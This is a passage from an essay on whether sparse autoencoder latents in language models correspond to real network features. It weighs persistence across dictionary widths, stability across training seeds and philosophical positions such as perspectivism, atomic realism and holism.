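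Persistence is also easier to achieve than it looks. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along them. The first 512 components stay the same however many more are computed, so by this measure they persist perfectly. Few people would conclude that they are the network's own features, because they depend heavily on which data the researcher analysed. The second prediction is therefore more demanding.

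### Sharing across training texts

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, on five collections of text. One collection contained all 13 datasets. The other four left out one multilingual dataset. Two of them split the remaining 12 datasets by whether they use Wikipedia, and two split them at random. For any two collections, between 26% and 59% of decoder directions had a match. At most 15% of principal components did, with a median of 1%.

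Requiring that neither latent have a rival match barely changed the range for the dictionaries, which was then 25% to 57%. Comparing activations gave a range of 22% to 61%.

This is better evidence for the theory than persistence is, because PCA shows that a method can easily fail the test. It is still weaker than the range of 26% to 59% suggests, because eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset, and shared texts should make shared latents more likely. But each dictionary came from a separate training run, and retraining on the *same* texts already loses many latents at these widths, so the shares found may be a large part of what was achievable.

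A compound such as "blue square" could also pass if it were common in both collections. The recovery principle rules this out for sufficiently common atoms, but only if its assumptions hold, including the one about the number of active latents.

Peng and colleagues also compared their widest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries. Because the two models use different activation spaces, they could compare only the latents' activations. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with at least 0.5. The shared latents include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetch plants. This overlap suggests that different networks distinguish many of the same topics, but it may partly reflect topics that are already distinct in the texts.

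### Taking an "Einstein" latent apart

A latent that recurs may still have parts. Leask and colleagues, for example, decomposed the Einstein latent with a second sparse autoencoder. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents, about 42 of them active at a time, and reconstructed activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The second had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder direction of the first.

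The Einstein latent's components included astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, as well as science, fame and Germany. A latent for rugby had components for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system had components for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The second dictionary explained 55.47% of the variance in the first one's directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture less than 10% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents' directions must share a good deal of structure. But almost half of the variance remains unexplained, so "Einstein" is not just the sum of the listed parts.

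Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent can be identified from its components. They had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of each latent, and then of each component, based on what the latents sharing it had in common. Given only the explanations of a latent's components, the model had to pick the latent's own explanation out of five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

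The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers came from random latents. Someone who knows only that a latent involves science and Germany can probably pick a latent about Einstein over one about rugby. The explanation of each component was also based on the latents that component helped to rebuild, which would include the one being tested. Since each component helped to rebuild about 85 latents on average, this overlap probably didn't make the test much easier.

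Better evidence is that the components resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each component with the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the second encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the components are largely ones that a narrower dictionary also learns.

GPT-2 could still have a feature for Einstein. Its direction might point partly towards "science", so that later layers that respond to science also respond to Einstein. The directions would then overlap because the overlap helps the network, and a second autoencoder would still find shared parts.

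Peng and colleagues explain shared parts differently, as a sign that a dictionary has too few latents or too strict a sparsity level. The nearly perpendicular prefix latents in their widest dictionary fit this explanation. Training a second-level autoencoder on that dictionary would test it more directly. If the dictionary's latents are atoms, the second autoencoder should find much less shared structure than Leask and colleagues did.

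### Retraining with a different seed

The clearest challenge to individual latents comes from experiments that change only the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They counted a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching paired it with the same latent when comparing encoder weights as when comparing decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

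By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so a slightly lower threshold would still leave most unmatched latents without a match.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose trained more dictionaries. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched however many dictionaries they trained. Some of the unmatched latents were intelligible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10.

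The overlap also shrank as dictionaries became wider. A blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported the same trend under a looser rule, which required only that matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same partner, however dissimilar. At a width of 131,000, more than 30% of latents still failed this test.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. When latents were matched by decoder direction alone, the average probability that a latent reappeared in another run was about 0.75. Just over half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

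In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active latents more widely. They trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents for Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels and called a latent stable if it had a decoder match in both other runs. The table shows their results beside those of Gerasimov and colleagues.

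| Study | Network | Width | Active latents | Latent must match in | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 32 | 95% of other runs | 61.9% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 95% of other runs | 52.2% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 80 | 95% of other runs | 49.9% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 | both other runs | 64.2% |
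| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 128 | both other runs | 55.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 256 | both other runs | 3.4% |

The collapse at 256 occurred partly because 69% of those latents were never active. But even of the latents active often enough to study, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activation vectors have 512 dimensions, so this dictionary could use half that many directions on every input. With so many directions available, many different sets of latents can probably rebuild a vector about equally well, and training would do little to favor any one set.

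At 64 and 128 active latents, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of latents that did match. The median for the second-best match was at most 0.03. Matched latents therefore seem to be the same unit found twice, rather than two of many similar units.

These rates may be somewhat higher than those in ordinary practice. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training texts in the same order in every run. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries more alike.

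### Does training miss the best dictionary, or are there several?

Even if a network has one correct set of features, retraining might give different latents because training gets stuck in one of the loss's many local optima. At a local optimum, no small change improves the dictionary, although a quite different dictionary might be better. Paulo and Belrose favour this kind of explanation. To rule it out, the convergence proof by Ghosh and colleagues assumes that training approaches the optimum, as well as assuming identifiability. If either assumption fails, latents could be unstable, but only a failure of identifiability would mean that the best dictionary isn't unique.

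Longer training removes some of the instability. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of latents that almost never recurred fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. We can't infer from the plateau which assumption fails, because training can stay stuck in a local optimum indefinitely.

In a more informative experiment, they pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, which contains many unstable latents. That is encouraging for anyone who wants reproducible latents, but it also means that reconstruction error barely distinguishes between quite different dictionaries. The further training even made some latents less likely to recur, which suggests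 that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different tests. For the same dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues report that any two runs can be expected to share 75% of their latents and that 52% of latents recur almost every time. Lim and colleagues required a latent to have a match in two other runs, which happens with probability $p^2$ if its reappearance probability is $p$. If the average of $p$ is 0.75, the share of latents that pass must lie between $0.75^2$, or 56%, and 75%. Lim and colleagues' result of 64% at the same sparsity level falls within this range, although it comes from a different network.

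Paulo and Belrose also required encoder weights to match, which accounts for some of the remaining difference. At a width of 32,768, they found that 42% of latents were shared under this stricter rule, while Peng and colleagues found 54.5% using decoder directions alone. These results are close, given how much else differed between the experiments. Both the most optimistic theory of latents and the best-known evidence against them indicate that a large share of a wide dictionary doesn't survive retraining.

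Both also agree that recurrence falls with width. On the atomic theory, this happens because wider dictionaries add rarer atoms, which training recovers less reliably. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found that the latents with counterparts in every run were mostly those active most often. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because they also found many unmatched latents that were more active than the fully matched ones. Lim and colleagues likewise found frequency to be a fairly poor predictor of stability, since a randomly chosen stable latent was more common than an unstable one only 61% of the time.

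The kind of vector may also affect how many latents recur. Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, while the seed studies used activations for individual tokens. Many unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to fragments of words, and representing a whole text may require fewer such latents. Peng and colleagues name internal activations as the natural next test of their theory. Until someone runs that test, high persistence in embedding models is only indirect evidence about a network like the one with the base64 latents.

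The findings on sparsity seem to conflict more sharply. Peng and colleagues attribute splitting to too few active latents, but Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found less agreement between seeds when they allowed more latents to be active. Both findings are compatible with the atomic theory if the right number of active latents lies in between. Peng and colleagues never allowed more than 128 active latents in spaces of at least 3,072 dimensions, or about 4%, whereas Lim and colleagues went up to 50%.

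The most reproducible latents may often be compounds, which would be a difficulty for the theory. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were the most stable. With about 62 active latents, 81% of their latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable, although they explained less variance than TopK dictionaries (83% against 89%). L1 is also the penalty that rewards merging "blue" and "square" into a single latent.

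Lim and colleagues found something similar within TopK dictionaries. Their best single predictor of stability was *crowding*, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A stable latent was more crowded than an unstable one about 82% of the time, although they had expected isolated latents to recur most. On the molecular account of Peng and colleagues, directions this similar are a sign of compounds.

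Lim and colleagues suggest instead that crowded regions represent important concepts, which every training run has to cover. Each explanation could be true of some latents. Applying a second-level autoencoder separately to stable and unstable latents could help distinguish the two explanations, because stable compounds should break into shared parts more readily than stable atoms.

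## Whether realism about individual features survives

Someone who doubts individual features could combine Massimi's view with the evidence of splitting in a short argument:

1. We should be realists only about what is robust across perspectives.
2. Individual features are not robust across dictionary widths.
3. So we should not be realists about individual features.

The argument treats dictionaries of different widths as perspectives, an extension that Massimi might not accept. Its conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because a person can decline to be a realist about particular features without denying that networks have features, just as a historian can decline to say who wrote an anonymous letter without doubting that someone did.

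The experiments on dictionary width compare latents, but the conclusion is about features. The network may have a feature for legal citations even if a narrow dictionary has no latent for it.

### Is robustness evidence, or what makes something real?

The first premise could mean that robustness is *evidence* that something is real, as agreement among independent witnesses is evidence that a robbery took place. It could also mean that robustness is what *makes* something real, as general acceptance in payment makes a piece of paper money.

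In Massimi's account, robustness is part of what makes something a phenomenon, but it is only evidence for the stable event behind the phenomenon. A feature that fails to recur might therefore not be a phenomenon but still belong to a stable event.

The constitutive reading leads to odd results if we apply it directly to features. The latent for the prefix "a" seems to disappear at middling widths only when too few latents can be active. If robustness made the feature real, the same network with the same weights would have the feature relative to one range of dictionaries and lack it relative to another. It makes more sense to say that some dictionaries are poor instruments for finding the feature.

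So the first premise is better read as a claim about evidence, but then the word "only" is hard to justify. Suppose a latent appears at a single width, and a researcher uses it to predict what will happen when certain neurons are switched off. If the prediction is correct, the researcher has some reason to believe in whatever the latent picked out, even though the latent does not appear at other widths.

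Massimi could reply that the neurons provide a second way to reach the same conclusion, so the claim is robust. That seems right, but then the two premises rely on different senses of robustness. The first premise is plausible if agreement between any good methods counts as robustness, but in that sense failure across widths doesn't establish the second. Counting only agreement across widths would make the evidence directly relevant to the second premise, but it would also make the first hard to believe.

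### When a missing latent counts against a feature

The second premise is false as a general claim. In the embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match at every larger width. The premise is true of many other latents, and the argument could still apply to those.

Peng and colleagues found that their wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as their narrower ones, plus a longer tail of specific latents. By contrast, when they used k-means, a standard method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, the clusters became strictly smaller as their number rose.

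A latent's failure to recur is weaker evidence against its being a real feature when a narrow dictionary would probably miss it even if it were real. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a narrow dictionary would miss a common candidate feature 10% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were an artefact of wider dictionaries. Someone who began with even odds and found no match should lower their confidence that the feature is real to about 11%. For a rare feature, the figures might be 95% and 98%, because a narrow dictionary usually has no room for it either way. The same failure would then lower confidence only from 50% to 49%.

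Limited dictionary size explains why a rare feature is missing from a narrow dictionary, but it doesn't by itself explain why a substring latent appears in only one run out of 96, since every run had the same number of places available. A realist could answer that many rare features compete for the last few places. If 1,000 equally rare features compete at random for the 100 places left after the common features are covered, each will appear in about 10% of runs. For a latent to appear in about 1% of runs, roughly 100 features would have to compete for each place.

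That is possible, since nobody knows how many rare features a network has. If so, this latent should begin to recur as the dictionary widens. The fall in average recurrence with width doesn't refute this prediction, because wider dictionaries also add even rarer latents. To test it, a researcher would have to follow individual latents from one width to the next, using several seeds at each width.

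### From recurrence to reality

Conversely, a realist can point out that some latents recur across widths, seeds and training texts, and argue that the best explanation is that the network has features that match them.

Philosophers of physics have defended inferences of this kind. *Igniting Realism* describes how physicists find robust patterns in data, called signatures, which a phenomenon causes as a fire causes smoke, heat and ash. Several partly converging signatures can establish a phenomenon firmly enough for it to survive changes in theory. But matched latents are less varied than such signatures, and are more like repeated measurements of one signature with the same type of instrument.

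Different training runs can all make the same error. Suppose a network represents thunder with the direction (1, 0) and lightning with (0, 1), and every text in the data mentions both equally strongly or mentions neither. All the activation vectors then lie on the line through the origin and (1, 1), and a single latent along that line reconstructs them exactly. That latent could appear at every width and from every seed, even though the network has two features.

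*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if two features always occur together in the activations, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. The network might still use them separately. For example, later layers might use the first coordinate to predict "rumble" and the second to predict "flash". A researcher could discover this by changing one coordinate at a time, but not by training more dictionaries.

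Recurrence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with features. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work on GPT-2 in which over 90% of latents recurred between seeds. That work used fewer latents and a ReLU encoder instead of TopK. An L1 penalty also makes latents more stable, but it favors latents for compounds such as "blue square". If recurrence were the only test of whether features are real, we would have to prefer small dictionaries and penalties that merge features.

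The inference still has some force. Dictionaries trained on a random network had few stable latents, so recurrence depends partly on what a network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that when a GPT-2 latent had a match in a dictionary for the next layer, the latent was usually stable, though this test isn't fully independent because each layer mostly passes its activations on to the next. Recurrence is good evidence that a latent reflects some regularity that training produced in the activations, but much weaker evidence that the regularity is one feature rather than two features or part of a curve.

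### Features as aids to inference

The most cautious response is to give up the question of which units are real. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. Massimi's comparison of models with blueprints suggests how this could work. A researcher supposes that the network is built from the latents in a dictionary, infers what an ablation would do, and tests that prediction. Two dictionaries with quite different latents can both be useful in this way.

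In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more realist view. They compare features to subatomic particles because both are unseen entities that researchers must posit and then discover. They want explanations to be faithful to the network's workings, meaning the activations an explanation gives should closely match the network's at every layer.

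This is a stricter standard than predicting the right outputs, but dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations with different latents can meet it equally well, as in the blue-square example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, but matching activations would not show that researchers had found it.

If predictions based on a latent keep proving correct on new texts, something about the network must make them correct. Those who treat latents as mere aids can accept this without calling the latent a unit of the network, but they must then be realists about something else in it.

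### Features restated as events

Massimi's account suggests that, instead of saying that a network has a base64 feature, we could say that base64 strings in the input raise the probability of base64 characters in the output. As Ritchie notes in reviewing Massimi's book, we often express lawlike dependencies as claims about what *would* happen. Here, if the network were given a base64 string, it would assign a higher probability to further base64 characters.

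In this bare form, the claim is true of any system with the same outputs, including an enormous table that lists a response for every input. Most people who study features want to say something about the inside of the network. We can add that the effect would shrink if someone removed a specified part of the activations, $V$:

$$\text{if } x \in C, \text{ then } E(x) \text{ occurs, and removing } V \text{ would reduce it.}$$

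The part $V$ might be a direction, a plane or a group of neurons. The claim doesn't require $V$ to be one of the network's own units, so a researcher with another dictionary can choose a different $V$ and make another true claim. Two researchers who disagree about the units can therefore agree about both experiments.

A feature could then be a name for a group of such events, much as Massimi treats "electron" as a name for a group of phenomena.

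On this position, researchers can still do most of what they do with individual latents, but they could not count a network's features or claim to have listed them all, because there would be as many true claims of this form as there are ways to choose $C$, $E$ and $V$. Massimi would probably accept this, since she does not take realism to be a list of what exists.

### Persistent features and atomic features

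Someone who wants a list of real features could include only those whose latents persist. Selective realists about science similarly believe only the parts of a successful theory that survive into its successors. They are wary of hindsight, because the right parts of an old theory are easy to identify once we have the new one. The same worry applies here, because a latent that has persisted so far might still split in a wider dictionary.

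The features that selective realism counts as real also depend on the threshold for a match, the widths compared and the number of active latents. And it would have to accept principal components as real, because they persist perfectly.

Under atomic realism, a feature can be real even if its latent does not recur. If networks have the atomic features that Peng and colleagues postulate, a latent is evidence for one of them, and it can fail to recur because the dictionary was too narrow, the sparsity level was wrong, or the training text rarely contained that feature.

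Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries with natural languages, whose speakers also need to describe many situations with few words. Linguists use the Swadesh list, a set of concepts for which almost every language has a word, including "river", "red" and "to drink". Perhaps any efficient vocabulary tends towards the same concepts. The comparison is suggestive, but people everywhere also have similar bodies and surroundings, which could explain much of the overlap.

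Atomic realism is weaker than its name suggests when one feature implies another, as the prefix "ab" implies "a". In such hierarchies, the features' directions aren't unique, so the theorem guarantees only latents that are active on the right inputs. The theory therefore supports realism about which inputs have a feature more than realism about the vector that represents it.

### Smith's doubts about the strong feature hypothesis

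Atomic realism needs a demanding form of the linear representation hypothesis. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak version, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Smith later explained that the support for the weak version consists of many fairly uncontroversial examples of linear directions.

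One of Smith's doubts concerns variables that a network might use only for its own calculations. A computer program that repeats an operation needs a counter to track how many times it has done so, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activated it would struggle to interpret it.

This is a problem for the assumption that features are easy to understand, not for the claim that they exist. As Smith acknowledges, the two are logically independent. A network could work entirely with linear features that people can't interpret, or represent understandable concepts in a nonlinear format.

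A second, more fundamental doubt comes from Smith, who follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in arguing that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched many moves ahead. It stores the decision, but it may not store the reason in any single place. If much of what a language model knows is like this, a complete list of its features would leave that knowledge out.

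Some researchers have hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. Smith concludes that this works only if the strong hypothesis is true. In a later comment, Smith wrote that the essay should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong.

Some of the evidence against the strong version can be interpreted in other ways. Researchers often cite concepts that form curves, such as dates and colours, as cases where a single direction isn't enough to represent the concept. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atomic features can trace out a curve if their activations are correlated, and they found small sets of latents that did so for dates and colours. This shows that curves are compatible with atomic features, but a theory with curves as its basic units could presumably describe the same data.

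Realism about *individual* features needs only the weak version. A network could have a base64 feature while doing much of its other computation in ways that no dictionary captures. But a realist who defends only the weak version cannot rely on the uniqueness theorem, which assumes that the whole activation vector is a sum of atoms. If the vector contains anything else, the proof does not rule out a rival dictionary that divides it differently.

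### Grindrod's holism

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, approaches features through holism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they place words with similar meanings near one another. They represent a word's meaning by its closeness to other words rather than its exact position, so two models with different numbers of dimensions can represent the same meanings if each word has the same neighbours in both.

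Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival view, that features are parts of meanings. For example, the meaning of "king" might be made up of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". This view can seem like it must be right, because the autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector by adding up latents.

Grindrod answers with an analogy. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips will be identical, so you can use the same strip to rebuild several words. The strips are parts of the printed words but not of the words' meanings.

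The analogy shows that successful reconstruction isn't enough to establish realism about individual features. It is less convincing against latents with known effects, because researchers have steered models with latents, and gluing on a strip of paper has no comparable effect. Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests a causal role, and that interpretable latents are some evidence for parts of meanings.

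Grindrod therefore looks at actual latents, using a sentence from *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". In the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, four latents contribute noticeably to the token "growing" in Grindrod's version of the sentence. One is for forms of "grow" and another for words ending in "-ing". The third seems to be for verbs about the passage of time in the first person, and the fourth for verbs about parts of the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the first already supplies most of its core meaning. There is even less reason to expect a small set of basic meanings from a dictionary with tens of millions of latents, far more than there are words.

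Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, located in the same network of similarities. On this view, a narrow latent doesn't have to be part of a broader one, and a composite latent is just as legitimate as a simple one.

The view's one condition is that features be countable. Features are directions, and between any two directions there are infinitely many others. If all of them were features, it would be hard to see how they could form a network of separate nodes. Grindrod appeals to the intuition that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature exactly halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall.

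Those examples are persuasive, but temperature is a harder case. We might well find mild weather halfway along the curve between a latent for cold weather and one for extreme heat, with other temperatures on either side. Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as how tall a person must be to count as tall, and requires only that the space be at least partly discrete. But we can know that there are gaps between features without knowing where the features are. Narrow and wide dictionaries have different sets of nodes, and the condition gives no reason to choose either.

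### Four latents under five positions

The next table applies these positions to four latents: a hypothetical latent for Arabic text that has a match at every width; the latent for the prefix "a", which disappears and returns; the "Einstein" latent, which Leask and colleagues decomposed into parts including science, Germany and fame; and a word-fragment latent that appears in only one of 96 runs.

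| Position | Arabic text | Prefix "a" | "Einstein" | Word fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to inference | Useful at any width | Useful where it appears; elsewhere, several narrower latents do its work | Useful for text about Einstein; its parts may be better for other tasks | Probably of little use, since such latents have weak effects |
| Event | Real if Arabic text has a distinctive effect | Real if words with "a" have one, even at widths without the latent | Real if text about Einstein has one, whatever the latent's parts | Could be real, but one run is poor evidence |
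| Persistent features only | Real | Not real, unless we exclude dictionaries with too few active latents | Depends on whether wider dictionaries keep it | No grounds for belief |
| Atomic features | Probably an atom, but possibly a common compound | An atom that middling dictionaries merge with others | Probably a compound | A rare atom, or an arbitrary direction in a shared subspace |
| Grindrod's holism | A unit related to words and other features | Doubtful as a unit of meaning, since it concerns spelling | A unit in its own right | Unclear, since nothing settles which directions count |

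All five positions are compatible with realism about the Arabic latent, and none gives much support to realism about the word fragment on present evidence. They differ mainly over the other two.

The prefix "a" is a problem for the rule that only persistent features are real, because there is a good explanation of why its latent disappears at middling widths. A selective realist can exclude the dictionaries where it disappears, but the reason for excluding them comes from the atomic theory. The rule gives the right answer here only when combined with some theory of what dictionaries can detect, so persistence alone doesn't determine which features count as real.

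Being made of parts doesn't in itself count against "Einstein" being a real feature, since water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Its reality depends on whether the network treats the combination as a unit. Suppose science, Germany and fame each contribute 1 to a later neuron, which subtracts 2 from the total and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The neuron outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 when any is missing. Removing any one part lowers the output by 1, and so does removing all three together, although the separate effects sum to 3. Such a mismatch would show that the network responds to the combination. If the effects simply added up, there would be less reason to say the network has an Einstein feature as well as its parts. Decomposing the latent's direction doesn't show whether the effects add up.

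### Realism by degrees

Perhaps we don't have to sort latents into real and unreal. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 38% of latents fell between stable and unstable. There is little reason to judge a latent that recurs in 94% of runs differently from one that recurs in 95%, or a cosine of 0.69 differently from one of 0.71.

A latent's degree of robustness is a good guide to how confident a researcher can be in it. A researcher can rely more on a latent that recurs across seeds, widths and training texts than on one that has passed a single test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting how stable latents are across seeds alongside how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. The review leaves open whether there are any "true" features for dictionaries to recover, but reporting stability is useful whether or not there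 are.

If there are atoms, it also makes sense to say that a latent can fit a feature more or less closely. If the widest dictionary's directions are close to the network's own, the narrowest dictionary's latent for "a" is a slightly inaccurate representation of a real feature.

It is less clear what it would mean for a feature itself to be 75% real. The available measures can also disagree, and we have no way to decide how much persistence makes up for a low reappearance probability, or how either compares with a causal effect.

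A latent with a higher reappearance probability is also not necessarily closer to a feature. A latent for a compound such as "blue square" can recur in nearly every run, while latents for real features that share a plane often fail to recur.
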